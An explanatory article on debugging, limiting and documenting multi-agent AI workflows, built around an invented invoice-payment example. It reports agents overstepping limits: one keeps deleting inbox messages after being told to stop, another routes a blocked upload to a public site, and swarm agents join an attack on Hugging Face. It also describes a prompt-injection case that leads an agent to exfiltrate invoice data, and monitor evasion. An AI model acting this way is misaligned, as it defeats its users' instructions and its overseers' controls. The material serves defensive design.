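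The manager can investigate one wrong payment without any of these systems, by reading the six steps in a few minutes and then testing the most likely cause. The manager copies the workflow, replaces the payment tool with a stand-in, and runs the invoice from step 2 ten times with the original request and ten times with a request that names the euro. If nine of the runs with the original request fail and none of the changed ones do, the vague request was almost certainly the cause. If only three fail with the original request and still none with the changed one, the evidence is weaker, because a change with no effect would produce such a result about one time in ten.

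The earliest mistake isn't always the best one to fix. Naming the euro prevents this error, but a stricter comparison at step 5 would also catch misread amounts and outdated exchange rates. The manager could do both.

Kawamura, Waki and Tateno (2026) describe a tool for this kind of repair in *PROTEA*. The tool scores the output of each part of a workflow, suggests a new prompt for a weak part and reruns the tests after the builder accepts or edits the prompt. The accuracy of a document-inspection workflow rose from 64.3% to 83.9% on several dozen documents. The developers reran a fixed set of tests after each change, so part of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to those tests.

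### Debugging tools tested on people

Most of these methods have been tested only on whether they match experts' labels. Two research teams each ran a study with 12 participants to test whether their tools help people find faults.

Hutter and Pradel (2026) built *AgentStepper*, a tool for developers of coding agents. It shows a run as a conversation, with a one-sentence summary of each message and the changes the agent made to the code. It can also pause a live run so that a developer can edit the next prompt or tool call. Six participants used AgentStepper on recorded runs, and six read ordinary logs. Those with AgentStepper scored only slightly higher on questions about what an agent had done, with a median of 67% compared with 64%.

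When the bug was in the software around the model, participants with AgentStepper found it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those with logs. The researchers excluded one person who already knew the agents. Average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with the logs.

For each of the two bugs, three of the five people using AgentStepper found the bug, compared with one of the six people working without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, although Hutter and Pradel call the difference statistically significant.

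In one of the bugs, a coding agent proposed a change and received a message that it had succeeded, but the file was still the same. The logs repeated the false message, while AgentStepper showed that the code hadn't changed. For the same reason, the manager should compare the trace with the bank statement.

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested *DiLLS*, which uses a language model to summarise a run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it and the individual operations. Each of 12 developers spent up to 20 minutes diagnosing one failed run with DiLLS and another with a plain log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 without it. Their confidence in their findings was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 without it.

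More reported failures and more confidence don't necessarily mean better diagnoses, since the researchers had no definitive list of failures to check them against. Developers who used DiLLS did agree more. Of the failures they reported, 58% were found by all three people who examined the run, compared with 20% for developers using plain logs. They may have agreed because they were right, or because the same summary directed them to the same parts of the run. None of the developers tried to repair the system, which would have been a stronger test.

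### Runs that nobody can read

A person can read the Morel trace in a few minutes, but a large team of agents produces far too much text for that. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Reading each for ten seconds would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

Ten seconds is also far too little. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, including text that never appeared in a message. Reading all of it would take one person more than 3,000 years of full-time work, at roughly three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

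People could trust the result without reading all of this because another OpenAI model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The writing and checking took 17 hours. But a checked proof doesn't show how the agents found it. As Davenport (2026) notes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had benefited from the data of a human researcher who was close to a solution. Answering a question like that requires searching the traces.

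Even a single agent can write more text than most people would want to read. Hutter and Pradel cite a study in which coding agents averaged between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens per run. Reading 1.2 million tokens would take about 60 hours, although much of the text is repeated.

The office manager has a milder version of the same problem. At ten minutes per trace, reading the traces for all 400 monthly invoices would take about 67 hours. A better plan is to read every trace that led to a complaint or an unusual payment, plus a random sample. With 20 random traces a month, the manager has about a 64% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of invoices. Ordinary code can check the rest for specific signs of trouble, such as a payment that differs from the order.

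### Explanations written by other models

Models can read run records that people can't, so builders increasingly rely on other models to summarise and judge runs. AgentStepper, for example, gives one-sentence summaries, and DiLLS summarises at three levels. Some researchers would go further and have models teach people how the models themselves work.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose conversations in which a model works out what a person already understands and explains accordingly. They imagine a model that can draw on a project's whole history, including its failed experiments, and point out patterns its developers have missed. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

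They argue that people will otherwise fall further behind as models improve, and that the best time to start is while models are mostly cooperative. Such a model could be quite useful to the office manager. For example, it might detect that the manager thinks the agent holds large invoices, and show two large ones that the agent paid immediately.

The researchers acknowledge that the proposal has limits. A conversation can leave out important behaviour, and a deceptive model could use it to mislead people. For these reasons, the researchers consider other methods better suited to safety-critical uses. They also expect these conversations to be hard to evaluate, because each person's questions change what the model explains. They don't measure how often a model's account would be wrong.

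The attribution tests offer the closest evidence. A model that names the wrong step in about half of short runs and three fifths of long ones will often give a convincing but wrong explanation of the failure. Summaries may be more accurate, since describing what happened is easier than finding its cause. But the summary "the subagent found the exchange rate" would be true of the Morel run and still leave out the problem.

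Zheng and colleagues found signs that models may process more information about a failure than their answers reveal. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of small models as the models read failed runs. On the short runs, the probe for one Qwen model picked the right step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 14% of the time with the best of three prompts. The researchers raised the accuracy of its answers to 30% by strengthening the connection between the relevant parts of the model.

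The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labeled runs, and it may have learned where annotators tend to place the blame. Still, the result suggests that a model's written explanation can be a poor guide to what its internal activity contains.

A builder who asks a model to find the mistake in a trace should ask for claims that are easy to check. "At step 3 the subagent opened a page with the dollar rate and reported 1.31" takes a minute to confirm in the trace, while "The agent misunderstood the currency" is hard to verify without reading the run. The builder can also plant a known mistake in a few traces and see whether the model reports it.

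### Should large swarms be illegal?

Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms. Davenport thinks a person needs to check the agents' work, which is only possible with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more agents, nobody can keep track of what they are all doing, and the potential for trouble seems to grow with their number. Davenport's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part.

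Davenport also quotes a Google DeepMind paper that draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources and calls ease of monitoring "the single most critical factor" in whether common governance can work. The paper draws a different conclusion from Davenport and expects agents to monitor each other, which would at least keep pace with the number of messages. But it admits that nobody yet knows how to do this, and agents that copy each other's cheating could be poor monitors.

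A ban based on the number of agents would also miss some dangers and forbid some harmless work. The office manager's two agents are well below Davenport's limit but could still send the firm's money to a thief. One person couldn't follow even ten agents that each write a million tokens a day. Thousands of agents looking for a proof on computers without internet access could do little harm, and a program can check their output.

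Davenport could fairly answer that the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to have a way out either. A limit on the number of agents is easy to understand and fairly easy to enforce, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has closed every gap. The disagreement is partly about how far people can trust such barriers. A limit is useful if they often fail, because a smaller swarm does less damage before someone notices. If they mostly hold, it is better to regulate what a group of agents can reach and which actions need a person's approval, whatever the group's size.

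## Setting limits on what the workflow can do

Nobody can read everything that a busy group of agents writes. But an agent can act only by requesting a tool, and the software around the model decides whether to run the tool. A limit is a rule that this software applies to every request, whatever led the model to make it. The office manager can therefore rely on the limit even if they can't predict what the agents will do.

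An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't a limit in this sense, because it is only more text for the model to take into account and no software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on after she told it to stop.

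### Taking abilities away

The simplest limit is to remove a tool. The manager can drop the tool for editing vendor entries from the records agent's list and have the software reject any call that names it. The number of possible sequences of one to six calls then falls from 137,256 to 55,986. More importantly, none of the remaining sequences uses that tool to change a bank account. But the manager then has to enter new suppliers and changed bank details by hand.

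This fails if another tool can do the same thing. A command line, or a general tool for updating the accounts, would give the agent back what the manager had taken away, so it is worth recomputing the capability closure with the remaining tools. Agents are also good at finding such routes, and Salerno and colleagues point out that they are designed to look for another way when denied permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it.

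Software can't reliably find all the tools with a given ability from their descriptions. Yan built a program that has a language model sort tools by what they do, then applies the user's rules to each type of action. When each type was banned in a simulation, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, but none with misleading descriptions.

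Read-only access is a milder restriction. The manager can give the mail connector an access key that lets it read messages but not send or delete them. The mail service enforces this limit, so it holds even if the connector has a bug or its maintainer changes the code. With read-only access, the agent can no longer mark an invoice as handled, so the workflow needs its own list of paid invoices to avoid paying twice.

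Read-only access also doesn't stop an agent from leaking information. Opening a web page sends its address to someone else's computer, and an address can contain text. An agent that has read a supplier's prices could reveal them by opening a page whose address includes them.

### Caps on calls, time and money

Agents sometimes repeat the same steps endlessly. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools with no effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returned an empty answer, the code added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again, no matter how many times this had already failed.

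Popular software for building agents offers caps on turns or steps, but a cap works only if it covers the part that repeats. In one project, the code could exit an inner loop, but an outer loop kept calling the model for as long as the model requested web searches.

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on attacks that use up an agent's resources, gives the caps used in its experiments. The invoice workflow could run with much lower caps.

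| Cap | *Bounded Autonomy* | Invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per run | 100 | 30 |
| Tool calls per run | 400 | 40 |
| Time per run | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time per tool call | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

These caps guarantee that a run ends. They also end some legitimate runs, so the manager should look at past traces and set each cap well above what a difficult invoice needed. Stopping a run halfway can also do damage. If the software stops the agent after it makes a payment but before it records it, the next run may pay again, so the payment tool should do both in one operation.

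Caps for individual agents don't limit the whole workflow if agents can start other agents. If each agent can start b subagents, down to a depth of d levels, a run can contain

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

agents. With five subagents each and three levels, that is 156 agents. If each may make 100 model calls, the run can make 15,600 without any agent exceeding its cap. The manager should cap the depth at one level, so that the research subagent can't start subagents of its own, and count all calls towards one total.

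Each model call sends the whole conversation again, so a cap on calls doesn't directly cap the cost either. If every call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, ten calls send 110,000 tokens in total, while a hundred calls send about 10 million, roughly 92 times as many.

Software can cap spending directly, but parallel agents make this harder. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, including one in which a user lost about €2,000, though the reports don't show how often this happens. One cause is that agents share a budget. Suppose a dollar is left and two subagents check the balance at the same moment. Each finds a dollar and spends 80 cents, so together they spend $1.60. When Khan reproduced this kind of mistake, the agents overspent in all 30 trials, but they never overspent when the software properly reserved the money first.

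But reserving money for a call means estimating its cost in advance. Khan's default method set aside four to six times the real cost, so it could refuse calls that the budget would have covered. The estimate can also be too low when a provider charges for a model's hidden reasoning. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for teams of coding agents, recommends issuing a warning at 80% of the budget, slowing work at 90% and stopping at 100%. This gives a person some time to step in.

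For the office manager, a cap on payments matters more than a cap on tokens, because a theft takes only one call. The payment tool could refuse any payment over £2,000 and send the invoice to the manager instead. It could also refuse any payment that would take the day's total above £10,000, so that the office can't lose more than that in a day through the workflow, whatever the agents do. Without the daily limit, a thief could get around the £2,000 limit by sending several smaller invoices.

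### What an approver can judge

Requiring a person's approval guarantees that an action won't happen until someone clicks a button, but not that they have understood the request. Approval makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments. Public n8n templates rarely include this step.

A single request often contains too little information for an approver to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could have come from the office manager's firm. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary,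 so the request seems harmless unless the approver knows how the agent created the file.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or refuse such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
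| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The last improvement, from putting the facts together for the approver, could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each interface. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may also have been more alert than the office manager would be, since half the requests they saw were bad.

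### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to approval requests as they get more of them. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) warned of this problem in A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. Each delegation or payment needs its own confirmation, so people start approving out of habit.

Anthropic measured the effect in 2026. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate proves little by itself. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is steep enough to take seriously, although the testers weren't working on their own projects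 and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check.

Some people respond by switching approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the request was hard to judge, often because it showed a command without its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file.

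Yan tested whether setting rules in advance works better than answering one request after another. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who judged every action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. Another group, who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, blocked only about 40%. The groups weren't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. That group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so "ask" was clearly a weak limit.

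Software can make fewer permission requests by running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can act freely without reaching anything important. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in Claude Code. But a sandbox protects only what someone has correctly configured it to protect. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges that every new capability needs more configuration.

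The other common option is to let a model approve or refuse each action. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making users choose between this and constant permission requests, since users may have little control over the model's decisions. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, far more than the testers blocked. It is a good filter, but it can't guarantee safety because it let the other 11% through.

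The manager could answer 400 payment requests a month, but would soon approve them without reading them. It would be better to ask the manager to approve only payments that are unusually large or go to a supplier whose account recently changed. Each request should show the account, when it last changed and who changed it.

Alternatively, a person could approve one list of payments each day, and the software would pay exactly what is on it. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people review plans more carefully.

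### Following information with ChainCaps

The thief succeeded because an account number from a stranger's email ended up in the vendor records. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that prevents information from moving this way. The program sits between the agent and its MCP servers, follows information from one tool to the next and limits where it may go. It is meant for cases where every call is allowed but the combination isn't, such as reading a confidential salary file, summarising it and emailing the summary.

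ChainCaps gives every value, such as a message or a tool's result, a set of places where it may still go, which Jiang and colleagues call a budget. Each entry combines an action with a scope, such as writing to the vendor records. Permission for a scope includes the narrower scopes within it, but not the wider ones that contain it. For example, a value that may go anywhere in the vendor records may also go into the bank details there.

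Someone first has to write a manifest for each tool, a declaration of what the tool may read, change or send, which a program can enforce. The manifests also set a starting budget for each source of information, Init(o), and the widest budget that a tool's output may have, Pass(t). When a tool t uses the values x₁ to xₖ to produce a new value y, the transfer rule is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

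The symbol ∩ means the intersection of the sets, which contains only what they all share. A value made from several others can therefore go only where each of them could go.

Before a tool acts, ChainCaps determines which values contributed to the request and allows the action only if each value's budget includes it. ChainCaps can't trace which parts of the conversation influenced the request inside the model, so it treats all of them as contributing.

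Suppose the manager in the invoice workflow keeps the tool for editing vendor entries and protects it with ChainCaps. The agent may show text from an email to the manager and use it to request a payment to the account on file, but may not put it into the bank details. The email needs the permission for payments because the agent has always read an email by the time it pays an invoice, so ChainCaps would otherwise block every payment.

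| Information | Show to the manager | Pay the account on file | Write to the bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harlow Paper's current entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new entry based on both | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent may believe the thief and request the edit, but ChainCaps blocks it. The agent can still show the manager the new account number, and the next payment still goes to Harlow Paper's old account. Rewording the email or having the agent summarise it doesn't help the thief, because the summary inherits the same restriction. If Harlow Paper really has changed banks, the manager can phone the company on the number already on file and issue a one-time permission for that edit.

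Jiang and colleagues prove that if ChainCaps allows an action without a one-time permission, then every source that contributed to the action had permission for it from the start. This holds for any sequence of calls.

The proof follows from the transfer rule. Information from a source starts with the budget Init(o). Each later budget is an intersection, so it contains only permissions found in all the sets that went into it. A value therefore can't have a permission that one of its sources lacked. ChainCaps checks the budgets of all the values behind a request, so it allows an action only if that action was in every source's starting budget. This holds for any number and order of steps, so nobody has to predict them.

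The researchers tested five models on 82 tasks, running each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without. In 56 of the tasks, someone tried to get information to a forbidden place. The other 26 were ordinary work.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
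| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The tasks focus on dangerous combinations, so the figures without ChainCaps don't measure how often agents go wrong in normal use. Most of the remaining failures involved hidden instructions in outside content, or commands and scripts whose effects ChainCaps couldn't fully detect. The invoice workflow avoids some of that risk because it has no command line.

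Restrictions also accumulate during a long conversation, because each new message can only narrow what the agent may do next. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult ordinary tasks, but 20% when it reset the conversation's budget between tasks. The manager should start a new conversation for every invoice.

The manifests are the weak point. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed all the ordinary tasks when experts wrote the manifests. It blocked 90.9% of attacks when the manifests were written with the help of a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the ordinary tasks failed. These percentages may come from as few as 11 attacks, but the gap between expert and naive manifests is very large.

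The mail connector shows how a beginner could go wrong. The manager might rely on the description of its third tool and declare that the tool only reads, although it also uploads each attachment to an outside company. ChainCaps would detect the request for an attachment and the returned text, but not the upload, so it would allow the request. The proof would still be correct, but it assumes that the manifests are accurate and that ChainCaps can detect the data movements.

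### Rules for combinations and sequences

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler labels. Its system, DSCC, gives each tool a policy that includes how sensitive the tool's data is, from Public to Restricted, and whether the tool sends data outside the organisation. Before a run, DSCC combines the policies of all the tools and keeps the strictest requirements. If one tool handles confidential data and another sends data out, it refuses the combination. During the run, it tracks the most sensitive data the agent has touched and ends the session if that data is about to leave the organisation.

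DSCC limits the whole session, whereas ChainCaps limits each piece of information. Limiting the whole session makes policies easier to write but blocks more legitimate work. In a catalogue of 16 policies, DSCC's stricter mode refused 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. Its looser mode refused 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures depend on the catalogue and don't show how many of the refused combinations were dangerous. Schneider and colleagues accept some unnecessary blocking because people can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task, but may not be able to undo a leak.

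DSCC would probably reject the invoice workflow, because invoices are confidential and a web search sends data out. The manager could do the research in a separate session that receives only the supplier's name, which would be a sensible change even without DSCC.

Adding a tool can only make DSCC's combined policy stricter, so Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer needs to assess only the new tool. But a new tool also gives the workflow new abilities. The thief needs to get false data into the workflow, and DSCC's labels mainly prevent sensitive data from leaving it. If none of the individual policies covers false bank details, the combined policy won't cover them either.

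*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses rules that can take the order of calls into account. For example, a rule might refuse an outside connection after the agent has read sensitive data, even if it would allow either action alone. The system made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, but the researchers designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so this mainly shows that the program applies its rules correctly. A version without the rules about combinations of actions wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios.

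In the invoice workflow, a rule of this kind could stop the payment tool from paying a supplier whose bank details changed in the last 30 days unless a person has confirmed the change. The rule should check the date in the vendor records, not just the current run, because the thief's email might arrive on Monday and the next real invoice on Friday. Ordinary code can enforce the rule without tracking information through the agents. The rule would also catch a false account number that a colleague typed by hand.

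### Whether limits make understanding unnecessary

Perhaps the manager doesn't need to understand the workflow at all if its limits hold whatever the agents do, just as a bank with a strong vault doesn't need to predict what each burglar will try. Schneider and colleagues come close to this view when they write that DSCC "does not attempt to predict the agent's behavior" and only restricts it.

This is partly right. Once the records agent can't change the bank details, it matters much less how often a thief could fool it, which the test emails could never fully establish.

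But somebody still has to understand the tools. The naive manifests failed even though the program enforcing them was the same one the experts used. Ravindran and Deochake similarly warn that a wrong rule or a missing exception can lead to a wrong decision, which the software will then make every time. The manager also has to know the business well enough to choose what to forbid.

Limits also can't ensure that permitted actions are correct. When the workflow paid Papeterie Morel £877.86 instead of £1,000, it paid a real supplier, used the account on file and stayed well below the cap. The data came from permitted sources, and a manager asked to approve the payment from a short description would have had no reason to refuse.

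The manager could add a rule that the payment must match the order exactly. That would have prevented the mistake, but the manager knows to add it only because someone worked out from the trace what went wrong. The rule would also block payments with genuine discounts, so it would need exceptions, and other mistakes would need other rules. If the manager kept adding rules until they guaranteed that every payment was correct, the manager would have written most of the script that the agent was supposed to replace.

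## Writing the record that others rely on

Suppose the office manager leaves the firm. The colleague who takes over will notice that the workflow blocks payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the last 30 days. If nobody has written down that the rule is there to prevent theft, the colleague might delete it the first time it delays a genuine payment.

People outside the office also need a written record. A customer who asks the firm to pay their bills will want to know who else sees the invoices and how often payments go wrong. An auditor will want to check that payments followed the firm's rules. A regulator will ask what the workflow is for and who is legally responsible for it. Papeterie Morel, which was underpaid by £122.14, needs the name of someone who can correct the payment, and its lawyer would ask whether the firm already knew about the fault.

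### A record for the invoice workflow

By now the manager has removed the records agent's tool for editing vendor entries, moved the PDF conversion onto the office computer and set limits on payments. The record might look like this example, which uses invented test results.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pays suppliers' invoices that match an order. Not for wages, refunds or decisions about people. |
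| Parts | One language model, a records agent with six tools, a research subagent with two, one mail connector, three skills. Full list in a separate file, dated 30 November 2026. |
| Data and actions | Reads the invoice mailbox and vendor records. Sends invoice text to the model provider and suppliers' names to the search provider. Can pay accounts on file. Can't send email or change bank details. |
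| Known failures | Used the dollar rate for an invoice in euros (corrected). Paid an invoice again after a reminder (corrected). |
| Test results | 12 November 2026: 98 of 100 ordinary invoices right, 276 of 300 runs on rare cases right. No tests with credit notes. |
| Limits in force | £2,000 per payment unless the manager approves it, £10,000 per day, no payment within 30 days of a change of bank details unless a person has confirmed it. |
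| Person responsible | The office manager, or a named deputy, with phone numbers. |
| Switch off if | Money goes to an account that isn't on file, a tool's definition changes without notice, two payments in a month are wrong, or neither responsible person is available. To switch off, disconnect the payment tool. |

The known failures are probably the most useful entry and the easiest to leave out. The manager should keep corrected failures on the list, because a new model or an edited skill can bring them back. The manager should also get agreement in advance on when to switch the workflow off, because once something has gone wrong, people who depend on it will find reasons to keep it running.

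Different readers should get different copies of the record. A thief who knows that payments above £2,000 need approval can avoid it by sending an invoice for £1,900. The colleague and the auditor need the exact limits, but customers don't, so the customers' copy should leave them out.

### What an agent card contains

Some companies already publish a short machine-readable record of their agents, called an agent card. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. Google introduced A2A in April 2025, and in August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that common protocols are meant to save businesses from building custom connections between agents that run on different models and platforms.

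The card is a file at a fixed address on the agent operator's website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where others can reach it, the optional features it supports, the formats it accepts and returns, and its skills. A skill on a card is an advertised ability with a name, a description and some tags, not a folder of instructions. The card may also name the company and include login requirements, a documentation link and a digital signature.

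Suppose Harlow Paper sets up a billing agent whose card lists two skills, sending invoices and correcting them. The records agent could send it a request to correct an invoice and get a task number back. It would see the task change from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", and then receive the corrected invoice. Nothing it received would show whether a person at Harlow Paper had approved the correction, which model had written it, or whether the billing agent had passed the invoice to another company.

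The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents cooperate without having to share their thoughts, plans or the workings of their tools, a principle it calls "opaque execution". Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, names this as the main difference from MCP, since an agent using A2A sees the other agent's card and the progress of a task but not its tools, memory or model. Harlow Paper can therefore replace its model without asking its customers to change anything, and its competitors can't read its instructions.

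The drawback is that the firm knows very little about an agent it relies on. Unlike the manager's record, the card has no fields for known failures, test results, limits or conditions for switching the agent off. A signature can confirm who issued the card, but not that the description is true. Harlow Paper could use the documentation link for a fuller record, but the protocol doesn't require one.

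### What developers disclose

Researchers from Cambridge, MIT and other universities compiled the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 prominent agents. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap*, a blog post about the study by Liarokapis (2026), adds that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no independent testing for 23.

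A missing document doesn't prove that nobody tested the agent, and some companies may show their results only to paying customers. The findings may also contain errors that nobody reported. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. The Index covers agents as they were at the end of 2025, so it won't include anything developers have published since.

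Large developers also publish system cards, which report how a new model did in the developer's own tests. The manager might learn from the system card for the records agent's model how often the model followed hidden instructions on a web page. But the card can't cover the mail connector, the reconciliation skill or the payment limit, because the developer has never seen them. It also can't show what those parts make possible together, which only the firm can test.

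The Index rates business agents at level 1 or 2 on its autonomy scale while someone is designing them, but at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use. A builder who watched every step during set-up may therefore have seen a much less independent agent than the one that later runs unattended, which is another reason not to rely on product documents alone.

### Who answers for other people's parts

The firm bought goods from Papeterie Morel, so it owes the supplier the missing £122.14 no matter whose part was faulty. Whether the firm can recover any losses from the author of a part depends largely on their contract, and free software usually comes without a warranty.

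Regulators divide responsibility differently. Suppose the firm also runs the workflow at a branch in Ireland, so the EU's AI Act applies. The Act has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that legislators chose a broad definition of AI systems to avoid updating it for every new design.

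The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes starting to use it oneself. A deployer uses a system under their own authority for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, from the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, concludes that a company that builds an agent for internal use is both provider and deployer. The invented firm is therefore both, even though other people made nearly all the parts. If it had bought a finished agent as a service, it would usually be only a deployer.

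Being a provider of the invoice workflow involves little work. The firm must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, and going through the record with the new colleague would be a sensible start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty in July. Since 2 August 2026, agents that deal with people must also disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act, as Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* explains. This requirement hardly affects the records agent yet, because it can't send email. If the manager lets it ask suppliers for missing order numbers, calling itself the firm's "assistant" probably won't meet the requirement.

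The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include certain systems for recruitment, education and credit. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, but people can easily reuse a workflow for something else. Suppose a colleague connects a copy to the recruitment mailbox to read applications, look applicants up on the web and rank them. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) summarises draft guidelines under which the agents would count as one system if each one's output influences the decision. That system could still be high-risk even if a person made the final choice.

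The next table compares the main duties in the two cases. It is based on the current text of Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the supply chain.

| Who | Invoice workflow | Workflow that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | AI literacy, and disclosure if the agent deals with people | Also risk management, technical documentation, monitoring and registration |
| The company behind the model | Duties for general-purpose models | Also a written agreement with the firm on information and assistance |
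| The author of a paid connector | Nothing under Article 25 | A written agreement with the firm on information and assistance |
| The author of a free, open-source connector | Nothing under Article 25 | Nothing under Article 25 |

This leaves a gap where the firm most needs help. If the mail connector that uploaded the firm's PDFs was free and open source, its author would owe the firm no explanation under Article 25, even for a high-risk workflow, though data protection law or a contract might still require one. The exemption is understandable, because a volunteer can't negotiate with every firm that installs their code, and anyone can read the code, although being able to read it is little help to an office manager who doesn't program.

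A firm may also turn someone else's finished system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants. The firm then becomes that system's provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July amendment, the original provider must give the firm technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The manager should look for such a statement before building on a product.

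The duties for high-risk AI in areas like recruitment start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still in draft in November.

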